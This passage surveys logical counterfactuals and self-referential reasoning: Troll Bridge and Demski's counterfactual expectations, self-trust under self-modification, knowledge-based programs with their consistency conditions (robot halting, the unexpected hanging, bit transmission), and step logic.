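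The agent could instead occasionally try an action at random and learn from the result. This can work if the agent cannot predict when it will do so, but it reveals only what happens when the agent acts unpredictably. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, you apply for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read your source code. A single random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer could not foresee it, but the interviewer would foresee a habit of stealing and not hire you.

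Random trials do not solve Troll Bridge either, since a random crossing is another "dumb reason". Demski reports a version in which the agent uses logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. The agent may cross safely for a long time, receiving 10 for each crossing, until it finds the Löbian proof and stops. An agent that learns only from rewards, without reasoning about proofs, can keep crossing if its initial expectation of success is high enough.

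### Telling good conditionals from bad ones

Eisenstat devised his original version of Troll Bridge to test Scott Garrabrant's proposal that if both "a leads to u" and "a does not lead to u" are provable, the one with the much shorter proof describes the real consequence of a. The agent searches only for proofs up to length n. The length of its proof that crossing is bad grows only logarithmically with n. One can also prove that crossing is good by running the agent and seeing that it does not cross, but such a proof must be longer than n, or the agent would have found it and crossed. The wrong conditional therefore has the much shorter proof. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed a new version of the idea, but Eisenstat found a counterexample to that as well.

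Demski (2021), in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, wants an agent that crosses the bridge while still accepting everything it proves. He separates two expectations that the probabilistic agent treats as one:

- The conditional expectation is what the agent expects after adding "I cross" to its beliefs. It has to agree with any proof about crossing.
- The counterfactual expectation is the one the agent uses to choose. It does not have to agree with such proofs.

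Suppose the agent's conditional and counterfactual expectations for crossing are both 10. If the agent proved Cross → −10, its conditional expectation would fall to −10, but its counterfactual expectation could stay at 10. It would then cross because crossing looked best, and the troll would leave the bridge alone. The proof would therefore not make Cross → −10 true, and the Löbian argument would fail. Since the agent never finds the proof, its two expectations stay equal.

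Demski argues that they should agree in situations that really occur, because otherwise someone could offer the agent a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. They may differ only in a hypothetical case like the one above. His proposal has no chicken rule, and the agent tries an unfamiliar action only if it expects to learn enough from it. But he had not constructed an agent that learns suitable counterfactual expectations, so the example shows only that the Löbian argument can be blocked.

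In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when an agent can trust itself, in the sense that it could rewrite its own decision procedure but has no reason to. Löb's theorem had obstructed such results for agents that rely on proofs. Demski and colleagues turn to probabilities because Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. The danger remains in Troll Bridge, where the agent uses probabilities but also gives probability 1 to whatever it proves, so the ordinary version of Löb's theorem still applies to its proofs.

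Their agent knows its decision rule but not the action that the rule will select. In symbols, it is certain that

my action = the a with the highest E(payoff | I do a),

where E is the agent's expectation, but it has not worked out which a this is. The chicken rule keeps an agent ignorant by threatening to make its proofs false. Here the agent is ignorant because it has not finished the calculation.

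Demski and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. This bears on Benson-Tilsen's question of whether an agent would delete part of its own code, although the agent in Demski and colleagues' proof has no chicken rule to delete. The assumptions are strong. For example, each modification can change the agent's response to only one observation, and the agent must be able to estimate how good its best action will be before it knows what that action is. Demski and colleagues compare this estimate to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

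They call their results mathematical sketches and leave open how an agent with limited computing power should assign the probabilities. Their formula also works only if every action under consideration has a probability above zero, so an agent that finishes the calculation early and becomes certain of its choice will again divide zero by zero.

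## Programs that test their own knowledge, and reasoning in stages

The logics described so far do not represent time. Adding time lets an agent's knowledge change as it acts, and lets its actions affect what there is to know. Researchers met the circular equation again in this setting when studying distributed systems, in which machines cooperate by exchanging messages. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues study knowledge-based programs in *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995). These programs contain tests such as "if I know that x is not 1", which let a designer specify what an agent should do without specifying how it finds out whether the test is true. For example, a sender might repeat a message until it knows that the message has arrived, whether it learns this from a reply or from a guaranteed delivery time.

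### What an agent knows while its program runs

A state describes the whole system at one moment, and it is reachable if some execution of the program leads to it. An agent usually sees only part of the state. It knows φ if φ is true in every reachable state that looks the same to it as the current one. Unreachable states don't count, so what the agent knows depends partly on its own program.

Van der Meyden's lecture slides, *Knowledge-Based Programs*, describe the resulting circularity. The executions depend on which actions the tests allow, and the test results depend on which states occur in those executions. Fagin and colleagues turn this into an equation. We guess a set of executions, use it to evaluate the tests, and run the program with those answers. If the program produces exactly the executions we guessed, the guess is a consistent behaviour.

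Knapp, Mühlberger and Reus (2023), in *Interpreting Knowledge-based Programs*, illustrate this with a variable x that starts at 0 and that the agent cannot see. The agent carries out one of these commands, if it has one whose test succeeds:

- If I know that x is not 1, set x to 3.
- If I know that x is not 3, set x to 1.

All reachable states look the same to this agent, so it knows that x is not 1 if and only if no execution sets x to 1.

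| Guess: reachable values | Tests that succeed | Values the program reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | both | 0, 1, 3 |
| 0, 1 | "x is not 3" | 0, 1 (agrees) |
| 0, 3 | "x is not 1" | 0, 3 (agrees) |
| 0, 1, 3 | neither | 0 |

The program has two consistent behaviours because its commands form the mutually excluding pair again. For an agent that sees nothing, "I know that x is not 1" means that 1 is unreachable, so K plays the same role as "not" in a logic program. If R1 means "1 is reachable" and R3 means "3 is reachable", the commands become R3 ← not R1 and R1 ← not R3.

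Knapp and colleagues also give a repaired version:

- If I know that x is not 1, set x to 3.
- If I know that x is not 3, set x to 2.
- Whatever I know, I may set x to 1.

Now 1 is reachable in any case, so the agent does not know that x is not 1, and 3 is unreachable. The agent therefore knows that x is not 3, which makes 2 reachable. The only consistent behaviour reaches 0, 1 and 2. Written as a logic program, these commands are stratified.

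A new example with no consistent behaviour needs only one command: "If I know that x is not 1, set x to 1." If 1 is unreachable, the agent knows this and sets x to 1. If 1 is reachable, the test fails and the agent never sets x to 1. Fagin and colleagues have a similar program, which sets a bit to 1 if the agent knows that the bit will never be 1.

The conflict can also involve several agents. In an example from *Knowledge-Based Asynchronous Programming* (de Haan, Hesselink and Renardel de Lavalette, 2004), one agent controls x, which starts at 0, and another controls y, which starts at 1. Neither sees the other's variable. The first agent may set x to 1 if it knows that y is 1. The second may set y to 0 if it considers it possible that x is 1. If x can become 1, y can become 0, so the first agent does not know that y is 1 and cannot set x to 1. But if x cannot become 1, y stays at 1, and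 the first agent knows this and may set x to 1.

### A robot with two correct behaviours

Fagin and colleagues describe a case that arises more naturally, which they take from work on robot motion planning. A robot starts at position 0 on a track and moves forward at most one step at a time. Its sensor reports its position with an error of at most one. It should stop at position 2, 3 or 4, so its program is "If I know that I am at 2, 3 or 4, halt." This program has two consistent behaviours:

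- The robot halts only if the sensor reads 3. It can then pass through the goal without ever getting that reading, and so reach position 5. A reading of 4 might come from position 5, so it does not tell the robot that it is in the goal.
- The robot halts if the sensor reads 3, 4 or 5. It then never gets past position 4, because every possible reading there makes it halt. Since it cannot reach position 5, a reading of 4 or 5 does show that it is in the goal.

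In the behaviour with three readings, the robot knows where it is because it halts on those readings, and that knowledge is also its reason for halting. This self-supporting belief is useful because only this behaviour guarantees that the robot stops in the goal.

Fagin and colleagues treat a knowledge-based program as a specification that different ordinary programs can satisfy, so they do not see allowing several behaviours as a fault in itself. A programmer who expected the robot to stop would still have to exclude the other behaviour.

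### Why a clock helps

Giving the robot a clock excludes this behaviour. At time 3 the robot cannot be past position 3, and if the sensor reads 4, it cannot be before position 3. So the robot knows it is in the goal and has to halt, even though the reading is not 3. Fagin and colleagues show that only the behaviour with three readings remains.

We would like to construct a behaviour moment by moment, by evaluating the tests at the initial states, finding the states at time 1, and continuing in the same way. This works only if we can evaluate each test from the states we already have. Whenever an agent does not know φ, those states must include a counterexample, a state that looks the same to the agent, occurs no later than the present one, and makes φ false. Fagin and colleagues call this condition providing witnesses.

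A system is synchronous if every agent can always tell the time. Such agents never confuse states from different times, so any counterexample occurs at the present time and the construction has already produced it. Fagin and colleagues prove that a program has exactly one consistent behaviour if:

1. the system provides witnesses;
2. no test refers to the future;
3. no outside restriction on executions excludes a beginning that the program can produce.

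Condition 3 prevents a restriction from removing a witness after the construction has relied on it. Condition 2 matters even with a clock. An agent that sets a bit to 1 if it knows the bit will never be 1 still has no consistent behaviour, because its test depends on what it does later.

Knapp and colleagues describe the more general condition behind this result, dependence on the past. If two behaviours agree on the first k steps, the tests must give the same answers in both at every state those steps reach. A program has at most one consistent behaviour if and only if its tests meet this condition for all its consistent behaviours. Synchrony guarantees witnesses, and witnesses guarantee dependence on the past, but not the other way round. The repaired program for x has exactly one behaviour but does not provide witnesses. At the start, the agent fails to know that x is not 1 only because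 of a later state.

A new calculation shows how adding a clock changes the behaviour of the original program for x. At time 0 the agent knows that x is 0, so both tests succeed and it may set x to either 1 or 3. The only consistent behaviour therefore reaches 0, 1 and 3. The command "If I know that x is not 1, set x to 1" also gains a single behaviour, in which the agent sets x to 1. But the clock changes what the tests mean, because "I know that x is not 1" now requires only that x is not 1 at that time, rather than that x never becomes 1.

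Even a program with a unique behaviour can be nonmonotonic. Fagin and colleagues discuss the muddy children puzzle, in which each child sees the others' foreheads but not its own. Their father says that at least one forehead is muddy and keeps asking whether anyone knows if their own is muddy. A child who sees k muddy foreheads answers "no" k times and then "yes". So if at least two children are muddy, nobody says "yes" to the first question, but they all do if it is common knowledge from the start that every child is muddy.

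Beverly Sanders pointed out in 1991 that a knowledge-based program can lose a guarantee when its initial conditions become more specific. *A Note on Knowledge-Based Programs and Specifications* gives examples where one would not want such guarantees to persist.

### Computing a behaviour by repetition

De Haan and colleagues wanted every knowledge-based program to have exactly one meaning, even if the agents cannot tell how much time has passed. Their method starts by treating every sequence of states as possible, so that agents know as little as possible. It evaluates the program's tests, computes the executions that result, and repeats this with those executions. If the set of executions stops changing, it is the program's meaning. Otherwise the sets eventually repeat in a loop, and the method selects the first set in the loop that does not contain the next one. They argue that this gives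 agents as much justified knowledge as possible without contradictory knowledge.

They apply the method to the unexpected hanging. A judge tells a prisoner that he will hang at noon on one of the next seven days, and that he will not know that morning that the day has come. The prisoner reasons that he cannot hang on the last day, because if he were still alive that morning, he would know. The same argument then rules out the sixth day, and so on back to the first. He concludes that he will not hang, and is surprised when the executioner comes on the third day.

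In the program, the prisoner sees which day it is and whether he is alive, but not which day the judge has chosen. If today is not the chosen day, the program moves on to the next day. If it is and the prisoner does not know it, the executioner hangs him. In the first round of the computation, the prisoner knows nothing about the chosen day, so he can be hanged on any of the seven days. In the second round, a prisoner who is alive on the last morning knows that it is the chosen day, so he cannot be hanged then. Further rounds change nothing, so he can still be hanged on any of the first six days.

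The prisoner's argument goes no further because the judge may still have chosen the last day, in which case the program would get stuck with the prisoner alive. On the sixth morning he therefore considers both remaining days possible and doesn't know that he will hang that day. To exclude the sixth day, he would need the premise that the hanging is certain, which the program does not guarantee. A new calculation gives the same result without repetition by constructing the behaviour day by day, which is possible because the prisoner sees which day it is.

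The method does less well with the original program for x. If every value is possible, the agent knows nothing about x, both tests fail, and only 0 is reachable. With only 0 reachable, both tests succeed, so 0, 1 and 3 are reachable. Both tests then fail again, and the two sets of reachable values keep alternating. By the rule for loops, the program means that the agent does nothing. But an agent that did nothing would know that x is neither 1 nor 3, so its program would require it to act. De Haan and colleagues think their choice may be improvable, and they fear that it does not allow very useful rules for proving programs correct.

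### What must happen and what cannot

Knapp and colleagues object that the method gives a meaning even to contradictory programs. They instead adapt an analysis that Gérard Berry devised for Esterel, a programming language for embedded systems. In Esterel, whether a program sends a signal can depend on whether that same signal is present.

The analysis tracks which states must be reachable and which might be. "I know φ" counts as true if φ holds in every state that might be reachable and looks the same as the current one. It counts as false if φ fails in a state that must be reachable and looks the same as the current one. Otherwise it is undecided. The table shows how the analysis handles the repaired program for x.

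| Round | Must be reachable | Can be reachable |
|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |

The analysis never withdraws a result. Every consistent behaviour lies between the final bounds, so if the bounds are equal, the program has exactly one consistent behaviour. Knapp and colleagues prove that the bounds always become equal for synchronous programs.

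Unequal bounds are harder to interpret. One of Knapp and colleagues' examples, restated here in terms of x, adds a third command to the original program, "If I know that x is less than 2, set x to 2." This command rules out the behaviour that reaches 1, because the program would then know that x is less than 2, and setting x to 2 would make that false. Only the behaviour that reaches 3 remains. The next table compares the two methods on all five programs. The entries for the one-command program "If I know that x is not 1, set x to 1" are new calculations.

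| Program | Consistent behaviours reach | De Haan's method | Must / can be reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 1; or 0, 3 | 0 | 0 / 0, 1, 3 |
| Repaired | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 / 0, 1, 2 |
| Original with third command | 0, 3 | 0 | 0 / 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| If I know x is not 1, set x to 1 | none | 0 | 0 / 0, 1 |
| If x may be 1 for all I know, set x to 1 | 0; or 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 / 0, 1 |

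In the last program, the agent may set x to 1 because it might already have done so. Fagin's equation allows this, just as Moore's allows self-supported beliefs. De Haan's method selects this result because the method starts by treating everything as possible. Knapp and colleagues compare the result to a prophecy made after the event. Their own analysis leaves open whether x can become 1, which makes it more like the Kripke-Kleene construction than the well-founded semantics, which would make 1 unreachable.

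The analysis can also miss a conclusion that follows by cases. In another of Knapp and colleagues' examples, a program takes its only step if agent b knows that agent a considers p possible, where p is true in every state. The test succeeds whether or not the step can happen, because agent a always considers the actual state possible, and p is true there. But the analysis cannot count the test as true in the new state until it has established that the state is reachable, which depends on the test. For such cases, Knapp and colleagues suggest also running the program once with the lower bound and once with the upper bound. If both runs yield the upper bound, the upper bound is a consistent behaviour.

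### Testing what would happen otherwise

Some tests concern an action's consequences. Halpern and Moses (2003), in *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming*, discuss a sender that has to transmit one bit, a 0 or a 1. Suppose that every message arrives exactly five rounds after the sender sends it. A sender that repeats the bit until it gets an acknowledgement sends it ten times. If it stops once it knows that the bit has arrived, it sends it five times. Once should be enough, which suggests this program:

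"If I know that the receiver will eventually get the bit, do nothing. Otherwise, send it."

This program has no consistent behaviour. If the sender ever sends the bit, it knows from the start that the bit will arrive, so it should not send it. If it never sends the bit, the bit does not arrive, so the sender should send it. Halpern and Moses report that the program appeared in a draft of *Reasoning About Knowledge* and that they did not notice the problem for several months.

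The sender should ask whether the bit will arrive even if the sender does nothing now. But an ordinary conditional, "if I do nothing now, the receiver will get the bit", fails as well. In any round in which the sender sends the bit, "I do nothing now" is false, so the conditional is true and, by this test, the sender should do nothing. The same defect led the agent in the five-and-ten problem to take the smaller bill.

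Halpern and Moses replace the conditional with a counterfactual. To evaluate "if I did nothing now, the receiver would get the bit", the sender considers executions that match the actual one up to the present, and in which it does nothing this round. Every agent then follows its protocol, the rule that assigns actions to what the agent sees. Such executions may never occur if the sender follows its protocol, so if we include them among the possible executions, the sender no longer knows that it follows the protocol. Halpern and Moses therefore rank executions by likelihood, with those that follow the protocol as the most likely. The sender *believes* whatever holds in the most likely executions that fit what it has seen, so it still believes that it follows its protocol.

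If the program tests for this kind of belief, it has consistent behaviours in which the sender sends the bit exactly once. Suppose the sender's protocol is to send the bit at time k and at no other time. Before k, the sender does nothing, because it will send the bit later. At k, the bit would never arrive if the sender did nothing, so it sends the bit. After k, it does nothing because the bit is already on its way. This argument works for any k, so the program allows the sender to wait a million rounds before sending the bit.

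A new calculation shows that a protocol can send the bit exactly once and still not implement the program. Suppose the sender sends the bit at time 0, but would send it in the next round if it had not. At time 0, it believes that the bit would arrive even if it did nothing, so the program requires it to do nothing. The sender has to send the bit now only if it would not correct its own omission later.

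Halpern and Moses also let the sender test whether the receiver would end up with a correct belief about the bit. If messages arrive within five rounds, the sender can then send a message for 1 and nothing for 0. A receiver that has no message by the deadline concludes that the bit is 0, much as the airline clerk concludes that there is no flight if the schedule lists none.

### Reasoners that know only what they have derived so far

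All of these agents immediately know the consequences of their information. Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin and Donald Perlis dropped this assumption in their step logic, published around 1990. At each step, the agent has a finite list of conclusions, and its next conclusions depend on that list. We can write K_i P for "P is on my list at step i".

In step logic, an agent can establish that it doesn't know something simply by looking through its finite list of beliefs. It needs neither the unlimited self-knowledge of Moore's ideal agent nor a proof of unprovability. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis applied this method to Moore's example of the older brother. The agent finds no belief on its list that it has an older brother and concludes that it has none.

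The runs below are new calculations for a simplified version in which the agent takes one step to look at its last list and apply every applicable rule. The agent either keeps its old conclusions or recomputes its whole list at each step.

| Step | ¬K P → P, keeping | ¬K P → P, recomputing | Mutually excluding pair, keeping | Mutually excluding pair, recomputing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing |
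| 1 | P | P | P, Q | P, Q |
| 2 | P | nothing | P, Q | nothing |
| 3 | P | P | P, Q | P, Q |

Each run has a definite result at every step. If P_i stands for "P is on the list at step i", the recomputing courier follows the rule P_(i+1) ← not P_i, which has the same form as the logic program for even numbers. No atom depends on itself, so there is exactly one answer set, in which P is on the list at every odd step. The courier never settles on a road, but he also never contradicts himself, because "I had not derived P at step 0" and "I derived P at step 1" are both true.

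If he keeps his conclusions, he does settle on the left road, because it remains true that he had not derived P at step 0. His rule now means "If there was a step at which I had not derived P, then P", and its condition is much easier to satisfy than the original one, that he never derives P. The traveller with the mutually excluding pair concludes that he takes both roads, which none of Moore's expansions contains.

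If he also accepts that he can't take both, he has a contradiction. An agent in step logic can notice that its list contains a sentence and its negation, and leave both off the next list. Dropping them prevents the contradiction from spreading, but the agent still has no way to choose a road, and the two rules may apply again and bring the contradiction back.

The traveller can avoid this by applying one rule at a time. He then reaches one of Moore's solutions, but the order of inference determines which one, as with Reiter's 1978 rules. The order of proof search had a similar effect on some agents in the five-and-ten problem. Applying one rule at a time does not help the courier, who has only one rule.

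An agent that acts on what it has derived so far can also act too soon, as the bridge agent did before it had worked out the effect of the current on the piers. A designer could give it a deadline, with the rule "If I have not derived by step 10 that the bridge is unsafe, cross." The condition then refers only to the list of conclusions derived by step 10, which later conclusions cannot change, and the agent has time to finish its other inferences.

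Even with the deadline, the rule leads the driver of the heavy truck to cross the unsafe bridge, because he derives that it is unsafe only after he has concluded that he crosses. This happens even though all his statements about his own reasoning are true. To avoid it, he would have to work out before step 10 what would follow if he crossed.
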